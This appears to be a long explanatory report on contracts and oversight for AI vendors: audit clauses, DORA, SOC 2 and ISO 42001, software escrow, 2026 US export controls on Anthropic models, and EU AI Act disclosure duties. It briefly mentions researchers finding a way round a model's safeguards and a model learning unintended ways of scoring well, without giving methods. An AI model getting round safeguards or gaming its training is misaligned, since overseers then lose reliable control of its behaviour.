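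At the trial, the Post Office's expert argued from statistics instead. Horizon had produced about 3 million sets of monthly branch accounts, and he calculated that a typical bug had about a 2 in a million chance of affecting a given claimant's branch in a given month. The judge rejected this as little more than saying that Horizon was right most of the time. The expert had assumed that bugs affected branches at random, but the Dalmellington bug mainly affected branches that also ran a smaller outreach service. It had probably gone undiscovered for five years. A vendor whose triage assistant is right 98% of the time could make the same argument about the woman with the aching jaw, and the hospital would need her log to answer it.

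## Audit clauses and source-code review

The Post Office could get only as much audit data from Fujitsu as its contract allowed. A hospital that uses an AI triage assistant is in much the same position. To examine the software firm's records, it usually has to negotiate an audit clause before it signs, while the firm still wants the sale.

### The parts of an audit clause

An auditor compares what a supplier did with what it promised. If a supplier promises a hospital only to keep patients' data secure, the auditor can check passwords and backups but has no standard for judging a change to the model. The scope of an audit clause therefore depends on the rest of the contract. The hospital might have the supplier promise to keep every version of the system prompt, log every request in full and give 30 days' notice before switching models. The audit clause can then list the records that would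 show whether the supplier kept those promises.

Few hospitals employ anyone who could read a supplier's records, so the audit clause should let the hospital appoint an outside expert. Suppliers often reserve the right to refuse a competitor, and tend to ask for several weeks' notice and a limit of one audit a year. The notice period and annual limit are reasonable for routine checks, but after a patient has been harmed, the hospital needs access within days, and the supplier should be required to preserve its records from the moment it receives the request.

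The customer normally pays for its own auditor, and often for the supplier's staff time as well. A hospital can ask the supplier to pay if the audit finds a serious breach. It should also check that the confidentiality terms let it warn other hospitals of a dangerous fault.

Two further terms are easy to leave out. One extends the audit right to subcontractors, which for a triage assistant include the developer of the model. The other gives the hospital a remedy if the firm refuses an audit. Refusal breaches the contract, but the hospital may have to prove a loss to win damages, which it can hardly do without the records. A right to withhold payment or end the contract without penalty avoids this problem.

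### DORA and the vendors' standard terms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 30 lists terms that these firms must include in their contracts with technology suppliers. Every contract needs basic terms, such as a description of the service, where the supplier stores data, the supplier's duty to cooperate with regulators and the grounds for termination.

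The list is longer if the service supports a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. The supplier must then accept measurable performance targets, report developments that could affect the service, take part in security tests that imitate real attackers, and support an orderly exit. It must also grant unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit, including the right to copy relevant documents on site. No other contract term may impede those rights.

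The table compares those rights with the standard terms in OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) and Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025).

| | DORA, for critical functions | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The supplier's performance of the service | Handling of personal data | Controls and compliance with the addendum |
| Who may audit | The firm, a third party it appoints, and its regulator | The customer or someone acting for it | The customer or an outside auditor bound to confidentiality |
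| Frequency | The firm decides, according to risk | At most once a year | Once in 12 months, with exceptions for signs of non-compliance or a data protection regulator's demand |
| Cost | Left to the parties | Customer pays | Customer pays, usually including Anthropic's own costs |
| Alternative to an audit | Other assurance, by agreement, if an audit would affect other clients' rights | A summary of audit reports, where the law permits | None in place of an audit, but customers can request reports |
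| Use of the findings | No limit stated | Confidential to OpenAI | Regulatory audits and checking compliance with the addendum |

OpenAI's terms let customers audit the company only "to the extent required by Data Protection Laws", so a customer whose local law does not require audits may have no right to one. An audit must also be "minimally disruptive to OpenAI's business" and necessary to confirm that the company handles customers' personal data as agreed.

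Anthropic lets a customer audit its "applicable controls and compliance with this DPA", but the two sides must first agree on details such as the start date, scope and duration. A vendor could delay an unwanted audit by prolonging these negotiations.

Both clauses exist largely because EU data protection law obliges a company that processes personal data for someone else to allow audits. Neither mentions evaluations, system prompts or model versions. A hospital that suspected the developer had quietly switched to a cheaper version of the model could not use either clause to find out. A bank that used one of these models for a critical function would need to negotiate further terms, because a limit of one audit a year is hard to reconcile with an unrestricted right to audit.

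Microsoft offers extra terms of this kind only to eligible financial firms, through a DORA addendum and a separate Financial Services Agreement. The addendum covers monitoring and reporting and gives customers additional rights to terminate if they object to a material change involving an important subcontractor. Financial firms get these terms because their regulators can penalise them for accepting weaker ones. A hospital that buys the same cloud service would have to rely on Microsoft's ordinary data protection terms. Under these, Microsoft first refers customers to existing audit reports and allows a further audit only after both sides have agreed on its scope and fees.

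Even DORA does not mention model behaviour. A bank can bring model behaviour within scope by writing it into the performance targets, such as a maximum rate of failed or inconsistent answers on an agreed set of cases. European supervisors issued a statement on advanced AI models on 31 July 2026. According to Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA*, the statement places no new duties on suppliers, but they should expect more detailed questions from financial customers about how they govern model development and how their models fail.

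### When the integrator holds the contract

Most hospitals would never sign the developer's terms. Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?* explains that the terms of a third-party platform govern the use of Claude through that platform. BRYTER, a German software company, uses Claude models in its product BEAMON AI. Its *Addendum Claude* is an agreement between BRYTER and its customer, and Anthropic is not a party to it.

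In the triage example, the hospital's audit clause with the software firm covers the firm's own prompt, program and logs, but not the developer's records. The firm has a separate right to audit the developer, and under Anthropic's terms it could appoint the hospital's expert as its auditor. But the firm could use the findings only for its own compliance, and it can normally have only one audit every 12 months. If it supplied 200 hospitals, they would have to share that audit.

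A European hospital may have slightly stronger audit rights. When personal data leaves the EU under the European Commission's standard contractual clauses, the hospital can instruct the software firm to request an audit of the developer and can receive the results. Anthropic's addendum gives those clauses priority over its own terms, but they cover only the handling of personal data.

DORA's supplementary rules on subcontracting also require any subcontractor that supports a critical function to grant the bank and its regulators the same rights of access and inspection as the main supplier does. Many American banks do not want an equivalent rule. In May 2026, four US banking and fintech associations published *Third Party Risk Management* (Consumer Bankers Association, 2026), based partly on a roundtable with banks, current and former regulators, and suppliers including Anthropic. Participants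 thought DORA was too prescriptive about subcontractors, and said that a bank can face legal obstacles even in asking to read a supplier's contract with its subcontractor. The associations want regulators to confirm that banks need only check how well a supplier supervises its subcontractors.

That is sensible for a payroll company with dozens of minor subcontractors, but less so for a triage assistant, where a single subcontractor supplies the model that produces the advice.

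### Bargaining power

*New York puts bank boards on the hook for vendor tech* (Pape, 2026) cites a survey in which only 58% of community and midsize US banks had the right to audit their IT provider. The figure appears to come from the law firm Jones Walker's *Community and Mid-Size Banks Cybersecurity Survey* (2024), which covered 125 executives at banks with less than $50 billion in assets.

The question was broader than Pape's description suggests. Cint's *Cybersecurity Market Research with Mid-Size Banks* (2024) reports that it covered the contract terms the bank imposes on "vendors involved in high-risk or critical" activities. The most common answer was a right to audit, selected by 58% of respondents. Half required prompt notice of a data breach, and 27% required notice when a vendor used a subcontractor. With 125 respondents, the margin of error on the 58% is about 9 percentage points,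 even if the sample was random. Half of the respondents were chief executive, operating or finance officers, who may not know every contract in detail.

The survey does not show whether the other banks asked for an audit right and failed to get it, or never asked. The Consumer Bankers Association and its co-authors report that suppliers often refuse. Banks frequently lack the bargaining power to get audit rights from dominant suppliers, particularly in cloud computing and AI, because they cannot credibly threaten to go elsewhere. This evidence comes from a closed discussion and includes no count of refusals. The associations also have an interest in the conclusion, since they want regulators to stop criticising banks for failing to obtain information that suppliers will not provide. But PYMNTS's *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (2026) similarly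 describes small banks with few realistic alternatives to the companies that run their core systems.

Banks at the roundtable had one source of leverage over suppliers, which was to cite specific passages in US regulators' guidance. They worried about losing it if regulators made the guidance vaguer. The associations also suggest that banks report uncooperative suppliers to regulators, who could then look for patterns.

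Some smaller suppliers resist audits only because they have never dealt with a regulated customer and do not know what it has to ask for. A hospital whose software firm is in this position could get a good audit clause by drafting one itself. It has far less chance of changing the model developer's terms.

### Pooled audits

In a pooled audit, several customers of one supplier audit it together and share the findings. European financial firms do this through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, which Deutsche Börse, the German exchange operator, helped start. The group audited Google Cloud in 2020. DORA's supplementary rules expressly allow pooled audits. Under the same rules, financial firms are not to rely indefinitely on certificates and reports that a supplier provides about itself.

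If an audit of the developer costs $200,000, one hospital would probably never pay for it alone, but 40 hospitals sharing the cost would pay $5,000 each. The developer would also have to receive only one team of auditors, which may make it more willing to agree.

A pool of hospitals can check whatever its members have in common, such as how the developer approves changes to a model and whether it told customers about them, but not each hospital's own settings or the instructions that different software firms have written. The hospitals would also need the developer's consent to share findings before starting the audit, because OpenAI's standard terms treat audit findings as its confidential information and Anthropic's restrict what each customer may do with them.

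The Consumer Bankers Association and its co-authors propose a simpler option, a "common app" to replace the similar questionnaires that every bank now sends to the same suppliers. This would save banks and suppliers time, but banks would still be relying on the suppliers' own answers.

### Source-code review

An expert usually reviews source code on an isolated machine at a place the supplier chooses, looking for errors, security holes and undisclosed functions.

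Source-code review works well when programmers wrote the rules that decide the result. New York City's medical examiner used a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool to calculate how likely it was that a mixed DNA sample included a suspect's DNA. In 2016, a federal judge ordered the city to give the code to a defendant's lawyers. Their expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program dropped some data from its calculations, possibly without users knowing.

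Programmers write the code that runs a language model, but the model's behaviour also depends on its weights, which are stored in a separate file. In 2023, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a program of about 700 lines that runs Meta's Llama 2 models. A reviewer could understand every line and still not know whether a model treats chest pain as more urgent than a sprained ankle. If someone replaced the weights with weights trained to give dangerous advice, the code would be the same.

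Training code is more informative, because a reviewer can see from it how the developer selected data and which answers were rewarded, and therefore what the developer was trying to teach. It does not show what the model learned, which may include ways of scoring well that nobody intended.

The software firm's own program is a much better subject for review. It might cut off long notes, attach the wrong patient's history or switch to a cheaper model when the service is busy. It also converts the model's text into an urgency level. If the model wrote that a patient's jaw pain could be a heart attack and the program displayed level 4, a low urgency, a reviewer could find the faulty line of code. A hospital with a limited budget should therefore ask the software firm for a code review and the model's developer for evidence of how the model behaves.

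### The UK's Huawei centre

A reviewer also has to establish that the reviewed code is what is actually in use. Britain spent years on this problem with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In 2010, Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where security-cleared staff examined products destined for British networks, so British phone companies did not each have to review the code themselves. Huawei owned and funded the centre. From 2014, an oversight board led by a senior British cybersecurity official monitored its work and published annual reports.

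In 2019, the board reported that the reviewers had found 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used security library, in one product, in four different versions. An engineer fixing a flaw in OpenSSL could easily have missed some of the copies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attributed the defects the reviewers found to poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state had caused them.

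Matching the code to the products proved harder. Phone networks run compiled programs, which are produced from the source code. A reviewer therefore compiles the source and checks that the result is identical to the program in the product. Small, harmless differences can appear because a compiler may insert the date or a folder name, and another version of the compiler may arrange the instructions differently. Engineers can plan ahead to remove such differences, but Huawei's process for building its software was too complex and poorly controlled. In 2018, the board reported that the centre could not be confident that the code it had examined was the code running on British networks, and the board could give only limited assurance about the risks.

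The centre had permanent staff, government backing and a supplier eager to keep its British customers. A hospital would have none of these. Its expert would need to check that the compiled program matched the reviewed code, and would also need to check the weights, system prompt and settings, any of which might change the following week. Hardware attestation could make the comparison much quicker if the developer supported it.

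### Trade agreements

Some governments have demanded source code as a condition of entering their markets, and software exporters fear that officials will pass it to local competitors. Several trade agreements therefore restrict such demands. Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, which took effect in 2020, bars each government from requiring access to source code owned by a company from another member country as a condition of importing, selling or using the software. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in the code. The equivalent rule in the CPTPP, a trade agreement among mostly Pacific countries, is narrower because it covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure.

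These rules bind governments, so a private hospital can still negotiate a code review in its contract. Because the North American agreement's digital chapter also exempts government procurement, a public hospital in Canada could make a review a condition of buying an American triage assistant. Canada would find it harder to defend a law that required every foreign vendor to hand over its code before selling to anyone.

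The North American agreement has an exception for regulators and courts, which can demand source code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, provided they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. The agreement lists inspections and examinations separately from enforcement, which gives regulators a fair answer to critics who worry that the word "specific" could prevent routine checks before anything has gone wrong. Even so, in October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a source-code rule in global talks on digital trade, saying it wanted room to regulate. The text negotiators published in July 2024 had no such rule.

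None of these agreements was written with model weights in mind. The North American one defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result, and a file of learned numbers does not clearly fit that definition. A government demanding access to weights could argue that the ban does not apply, and the developer could reply that the weights are part of an algorithm and that the code is useless without them.

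## SOC reports and escrow

A hospital that asks its software vendor for an audit often gets a SOC 2 report instead, written by an outside accountant who has examined the vendor's controls. If the hospital worries that the vendor could go bankrupt, the vendor may offer to put its software in escrow, which means a third-party agent holds a copy.

### How a SOC 2 report works

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the standards, and an independent accounting firm must issue each report. A SOC 1 report covers controls that affect customers' financial statements, and a SOC 3 report is a short public version of a SOC 2 report.

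The vendor writes part of its own SOC 2 report, in which it describes its system, lists its controls and asserts that they are adequate. The accountant then tests the controls against the institute's "trust services criteria" and gives an opinion. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory, so a hospital should check which of the others the vendor left out.

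In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls were well designed on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also judges whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. If the software firm decided on Monday that two people must approve every change to its system prompt, it could get a Type 1 report on Tuesday that covers the rule. For a Type 2 report, the accountant would check a sample of the changes made over the period for both approvals.

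If a control did not work as described, the accountant lists it as an exception with the test results. Samples are often small, so they can miss exceptions. If 5% of the firm's changes had skipped approval and the accountant checked 25 changes, the chance of finding no exceptions would be 0.95^25, or about 28%. The accountant may still give a clean opinion if the exceptions found seem minor, and otherwise gives a "qualified" one. The hospital should therefore read the test results as well as the opinion.

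Most reports do not cover the vendor's own suppliers. The software firm would name the model's developer and the cloud company and list the controls it assumes they have, but its accountant would not test those controls. The hospital would need the developer's own SOC 2 report, which may cover different months and may also leave out the developer's cloud company.

The accountant also assumes that customers run certain controls themselves, which the report lists, such as closing the accounts of nurses who have left. If the hospital never reads the list, it may be relying on protections that it was supposed to provide itself.

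### A biased model with a clean report

Suppose the triage assistant rates women with heart attacks as less urgent than men with the same symptoms, but the software firm's controls all work. For example, two people approve every change, the backups work and no patient notes have leaked. An accountant could still give the firm a clean Type 2 opinion on security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, because none of those categories covers the quality of the advice.

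Processing integrity comes closest, since it covers whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time. But the accountant judges processing integrity against the vendor's own objectives. If the objective is to return an urgency level for every note within five seconds, the biased assistant meets it.

The hospital could ask the firm to adopt a better objective, such as a promise that changing only the patient's sex in an agreed set of heart attack cases would change the urgency level no more than 1% of the time. The accountant could then check whether the firm runs that test and acts on failures, though judging the test itself would probably take a specialist.

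A clean report is still useful evidence about the people and procedures around the model. If the firm's description of its system includes the system prompt, the accountant may have tested who can edit it and whether a second person approves each edit. Someone at xAI bypassed such a review before Grok began posting off-topic replies in May 2025.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the Cloud Security Alliance's controls

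ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems. A certificate covers a company's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits for AI. The company must also assess how its AI could affect individuals and groups. Certificates normally last three years, with a check each year. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025.

The software firm could hold this certificate and still sell the biased assistant. It might have assessed the risk to women badly, or recorded the risk and decided to accept it. The auditor checks that the firm has a sound process for such decisions and follows it, but does not certify any model as fair or accurate.

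The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes a set of AI controls and instructions for auditing them. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) directs auditors to take a sample of a developer's models and confirm that each went through adversarial testing, privacy evaluations and bias assessments before release. Auditors also check that the developer protects its weights against tampering, documents changes between versions and retests a model after fixing a fault. They collect the developer's existing SOC 2 and ISO reports as evidence of independent assessment, so the schemes overlap. Companies can post a self-assessment in the Alliance's public registry or have an outsider check their controls.

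These controls relate more directly to the model's behaviour than most of what a SOC 2 accountant tests. But confirming that a bias assessment took place does not show that the model did well in it. The developer of a general-purpose model may never have tested it on triage.

| | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Cloud Security Alliance's AI controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | Whether a service's controls worked over a past period | How a company manages its AI work | A company's AI controls, including some on model testing |
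| What the customer usually gets | A confidential report with test results and exceptions | A certificate with its scope and dates | Answers to a questionnaire, which an outsider may have checked |
| Would it reveal the biased assistant? | Only if the vendor set a relevant objective and included processing integrity | Probably not | Only if the vendor's own bias assessment covered triage and the customer can see the results |

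### Failures and the allegations against Delve

A company can have a genuine SOC 2 report and still suffer a serious breach. The accountant samples the company's controls but does not guarantee that they will keep every intruder out. LastPass, a password manager, advertised a Type 2 report in 2022. That year, an intruder broke into an engineer's home computer and then copied backups of customers' password vaults.

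In March 2026, an anonymous writer, DeepDelver (2026), alleged that the start-up Delve faked compliance for its customers. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. According to DeepDelver, it produced false evidence and wrote conclusions for audit firms that simply approved them.

Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* traces the allegations to a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft audit reports. DeepDelver analysed 494 SOC 2 reports and described conclusions written in advance. Some customers had paid only $6,000 to $15,000 for packages that included a Type 2 report. Delve later left Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it.

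Delve disputes the allegations. It attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Infinity Compliance reports that Karun Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, called the claims "falsified" and "AI-generated". Templates could explain the shared wording, but not test results written before any testing, if the drafts contained them.

These remain allegations. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, had not verified them but thought they were specific enough to take seriously, and complained that SOC 2 had become a box-ticking exercise. That criticism does not depend on what Delve did. A vendor chooses and pays its own auditor, and wants a clean report quickly because customers demand one before they buy. If customers only check that a report exists, a careful auditor has little commercial advantage over a careless one.

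IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may face the legal and regulatory consequences. With little effort, a hospital can look up the licence of the accounting firm that issued a vendor's SOC report, ask for the result of the firm's latest peer review (a check by another accounting firm), and read a few of the report's tests to see whether they describe that vendor's systems or could apply to anyone's.

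### The FDIC's certification plan

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits and supervises many smaller banks, wants to create a body that would certify banks' suppliers, so that many banks could rely on one assessment. Its draft plan, *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), is dated 21 July and may change. The body would set standards, and independent assessors would examine suppliers against them. A certificate could cover a company or a specific product, including a model. Participation would be voluntary, and banks could still use suppliers without a certificate.

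Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026) reports that the FDIC is working with bank and fintech trade groups, including the Consumer Bankers Association and the Independent Community Bankers of America.

The main argument for the plan is that banks duplicate each other's work. If 500 banks each spend 20 hours reviewing the same supplier, they spend 10,000 hours in total and mostly learn the same things. Small banks also lack the staff and bargaining power to ask hard questions. A shared assessor could do more than any one bank. The draft allows for software testing, technical validation and visits to the supplier. Certificates could expire, and regulators could suspend one immediately in an emergency.

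The main argument against certification is that banks may stop examining models themselves once they have a certificate. Under the draft, examiners would accept a bank's reliance on a certificate when choosing a supplier, and regulators would not penalise the bank for it. But certification is "not a safe harbor" from action over how the bank manages the supplier afterwards. A bank could therefore have little incentive to examine a certified lending model before buying it, yet still have to answer for wrongly refused loans.

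One assessor's mistake would also affect every bank that relied on the certificate. Separate checks by each bank would reduce this risk less than their number suggests, because 500 banks that send a supplier the same questionnaire and get the same answers are not making 500 independent checks.

Under the draft, banks would rely mainly on the certificate, while the assessor's full report would go to the body that issues it. Unless the final plan gives banks the full report too, they could learn less than they do from a SOC 2 report, which includes the tests and exceptions. The FDIC has also not decided how to fund the scheme. If assessors compete for suppliers' fees, they would face the same commercial pressure as SOC 2 auditors. Clark Hill questions whether the new body would have the expertise to certify the newest technologies.

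### How escrow works

Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026) and Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* describe how escrow usually works. Both companies sell escrow, so they have an interest in making it sound necessary, but their terms are good evidence of what a customer can buy.

The vendor first deposits with an escrow agent everything another team would need to run the product. For ordinary software, this means the source code, build instructions, and passwords for the cloud accounts it runs on. For an AI product, it can also include model weights, prompts, settings and training data. The vendor must keep the deposit up to date, and escrow agents now often copy new material automatically every day.

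The agent can then verify the deposit. The simplest check confirms only that the files are present and undamaged. In the most thorough check, engineers try to rebuild the product and run it without the vendor's help. Escode charges £1,400 to £1,850 a year for basic maintenance, and from £1,500 to more than £15,000 for verification. Codekeeper's *What the Fable 5 shutdown teaches every business that runs on AI* claims that almost no deposits are complete or usable when Codekeeper first checks them. Codekeeper sells those checks and may be exaggerating, but a hospital that skips verification could pay for years to store files that nobody can run.

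The escrow agreement lists the events that allow a release. Common ones are the vendor's insolvency, the end of support, and a serious breach of contract that the vendor fails to fix. When the customer requests a release, the agent notifies the vendor and gives it time to object. Codekeeper suggests additional events for AI, such as a steep price rise, a lasting drop in the model's performance, or the withdrawal of a model without enough time to switch.

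After a release, the customer gets a limited licence to use the material, normally only to keep its own system running. The customer does not become the owner and cannot sell the software or pass it to another hospital.

A vendor's bankruptcy can complicate an escrow release. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* warns that restrictive licences may tie up a failed AI company's assets, including its fine-tuned weights and rights to use other companies' models. US bankruptcy law lets a customer with a software licence keep using the software and enforce a related escrow agreement, even if the bankruptcy trustee rejects the contract. A hospital that only subscribes to an online service may not have such a licence, so it should ask for one in the escrow agreement.

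### Continuity and inspection

Escrow is meant to let the hospital keep using a product if the vendor fails. It does not normally let the hospital inspect the product while the vendor is in business. The escrow agent's engineers may see the code, but they check only whether it builds and runs. The biased triage assistant would pass this check, and the copy in escrow would be just as biased.

The hospital could negotiate broader access, such as an agreement that makes a serious patient injury a release event or lets an expert examine the deposit without taking a copy. Old deposits could be especially useful in an investigation. According to Codekeeper's *AI escrow*, the company copies prompts and other material every day into storage that nobody can edit afterwards. If the software firm claimed that its prompt had not changed on the night a patient was misjudged, an investigator could compare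 the deposits from before and after. A daily copy would still miss an edit made and reversed within a few hours.

Escrow works best if the software firm fails and the developer does not. The hospital would receive the firm's program, prompts and settings, open its own account with the developer, and run the assistant as before. It could do this without the model's weights, though it would need someone to maintain the program.

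If the developer fails or withdraws the model, the hospital will need the model's weights but is unlikely to get them. Codekeeper tells customers that they cannot deposit the weights of a model they use through a provider, although the same page lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the platforms it covers. Customers can deposit their own prompts and settings, and any fine-tuned versions they have the right to deposit. Escode includes weights in its AI deposits, but for a product built on another company's model, it lists the keys for accessing that model, which are useless once the developer stops answering requests.

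Only the developer could place a closed model's weights in escrow, and leading developers do not appear to offer this to customers. Slack, the workplace messaging company, found that developers of closed models do not like to give customers copies to run on their own hardware. Slack instead ran such models in what it calls an "escrow" cloud on Amazon's servers, where the developer could not see Slack's data and Slack could not see the weights. Despite the name, this arrangement does not by itself entitle Slack to a copy of the model if the developer fails.

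### What it would take to run released weights

Suppose a developer did agree to deposit its weights, and an agent released them to the hospital. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a trillion bytes, or about 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes). On processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, the hospital would need

1,000 / 80 = 12.5

or thirteen processors, just to load the weights. The model also needs memory for each request it is working on. Since servers often hold eight processors, the hospital would probably need two servers with sixteen. Newer processors with 288 gigabytes would reduce the minimum to four, but each one costs more.

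Renting sixteen processors at $3 an hour each would cost the hospital about $420,000 a year, or more than $8 for each of its 50,000 emergency patients. The machines would be idle most of the time, because 50,000 patients a year is about one every ten minutes. Forty hospitals could share the installation for about $10,500 each a year, if the licence allowed it.

The hospitals would also need the developer's serving software, or a substitute that runs the model correctly. Even a developer can get this wrong, as Anthropic did in 2025. The hospitals would have to replace the developer's filters, keep engineers on call at night, and repeat their tests before a nurse used the system. Most hospitals would find it easier to switch to another developer's model.

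### The 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of security organisations. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it was disabling both models for every customer. Its other models were unaffected.

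The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after nearly three weeks. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore access on those platforms.

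If the triage assistant had been running on Fable 5 and Anthropic had deposited the weights with an escrow agent, the hospital might still have had no right to their release. Anthropic was solvent, still supported its other models, and had not obviously broken its contract by obeying the government. Version pinning would not have helped either, since the government's order overrode any promise to keep the model available.

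A release could also have broken the law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of the models to a foreign person. Lawyers questioned whether answering a foreign customer's prompt over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it probably does not, because the customer never receives the weights, but that giving someone the weights probably does release controlled technology. Escrow would therefore have required handing over the weights, which was the act the government had the strongest case for restricting.

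Keeping the deposit outside the United States might not have solved the problem. According to *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, an article in Cyber Security News, the order also covered transfers within a single foreign country, such as one from a London agent to a London hospital. The agent might have argued that the order was addressed only to Anthropic, but few agents would risk US penalties to test this. An American hospital would have been in a better position if no foreign national on its staff had access to the model.

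Timing would also have been an obstacle. The agent had to give Anthropic time to object, and the hospital then had to find the processors, set up the model and test it, which it could hardly have done before 1 July.

Codekeeper claims in its marketing that escrow still helps in this kind of shutdown, because customers can recover their prompts and settings and use them with another model. That would help a company whose prompts were locked inside a service that had gone offline. In the triage example, the software firm still had its prompts and could have switched to Claude Opus 4.8 the same evening without an escrow agreement.

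The hospital would have had difficulty knowing whether the replacement was safe. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every product that might call the suspended models, including through automatic routing, and to check whether a substitute needed new validation or regulatory review. A hospital could prepare by requiring the software firm to name a backup model and by running its test cases on both models.

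*Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI* reports that foreign banks began looking for more suppliers because they feared losing access to leading models without warning. A second American developer might not be enough, since the government could restrict its models too. An open-weight model already installed on the hospital's own servers would be harder to take away, though it might give worse advice.

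The risk remains because the Commerce Department, when it lifted the controls, reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Cyber Security News, 2026).

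## What the law makes vendors disclose to deployers and to regulators

A hospital can negotiate only for what its vendor is willing to give, but a disclosure law binds every vendor it covers, including a model developer that would never sign a hospital's contract. The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to prepare two files about the model. The software firm that builds the triage assistant has a right to the shorter file and public authorities can demand the longer one, but the hospital has no right to either.

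### The two files on a general-purpose model

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to prepare two files about each model. Under Article 53(1)(b), they must give the shorter file to any company that intends to build the model into its own AI system. Annex XII lists its contents in less than a page. Under Article 53(1)(a), they must keep the longer file, whose contents are listed in Annex XI, ready for national authorities and for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

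| Information about the model | Integrator (Annex XII) | Authorities (Annex XI) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| How it works with outside hardware and software, and which software versions it needs | Yes | Not listed |
| Type and origin of the data, and how the developer curated it | Yes | Yes |
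| Amount of data, how the developer selected it, and checks for bias and unsuitable sources | No | Yes |
| Training methods, main design choices and the reasons for them | No | Yes |
| Computing power, training time and energy use | No | Yes |
| Evaluation methods and results | No | Yes, in detail for models with systemic risk |
| Adversarial testing, alignment and fine-tuning | No | For models with systemic risk |

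Under the Act, a model has "systemic risk" if it is capable enough to cause harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, which includes the leading models.

The most important gap for the software firm is that the developer does not have to include any evaluation results in the integrator's file. The firm may therefore know no more about the model's performance than anyone who reads the system card. The firm also learns what kinds of data the developer used, but not whether the developer checked it for bias.

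Developers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare either file unless the model has systemic risk. A firm that built its assistant on a small open model would therefore have the weights but might have no documentation.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027.

### The Code of Practice form

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025, which developers can sign and use to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form that covers both files. Each entry is marked for one or more of the AI Office, national authorities and integrators.

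The form sometimes gives the AI Office and integrators different versions of the same fact. The AI Office receives the number of parameters to at least two significant figures, while integrators receive only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. The form does not include evaluation results, which developers of the most advanced models report separately to the AI Office under the Code's safety and security chapter.

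Signatories also promise to give integrators further information they need to comply with the Act, normally within 14 days of a request. The software firm could use this promise to ask, for example, how the model performs on medical questions in Polish. Signatories must keep old versions of the form for ten years after releasing the model, which could help an investigator looking into an old case.

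OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Neither had therefore promised to use the form, but both still had to comply with the Act.

### What reaches the deployer

The hospital's main entitlement comes from Article 13, which requires the provider of a high-risk system, here the software firm, to supply instructions for use. These must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the firm measured it, the known circumstances in which it may fail, and how staff should oversee it. They must also explain how to collect and interpret the logs and, where appropriate, give the system's performance for particular groups of people. If the assistant rated women with heart attacks as less urgent than men with heart attacks, the firm should have to disclose that in the instructions, provided it had tested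 for this.

The software firm must give the hospital accuracy figures for the product, but the developer does not have to give the firm such figures for the model, so the firm has to produce them by its own testing. The hospital gets less information than the firm about the model, because Article 13 does not require the firm to pass on the model's architecture, size or data sources, or even to name the developer.

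A hospital that buys no high-risk system, but whose staff use a general chatbot to draft letters to patients, gets even less information. Article 13 does not apply because drafting letters is not a high-risk use. Annex XII does not apply either, because the hospital is not building an AI system. The hospital can read only what the developer publishes, including the public summary of training content that Article 53(1)(d) requires.

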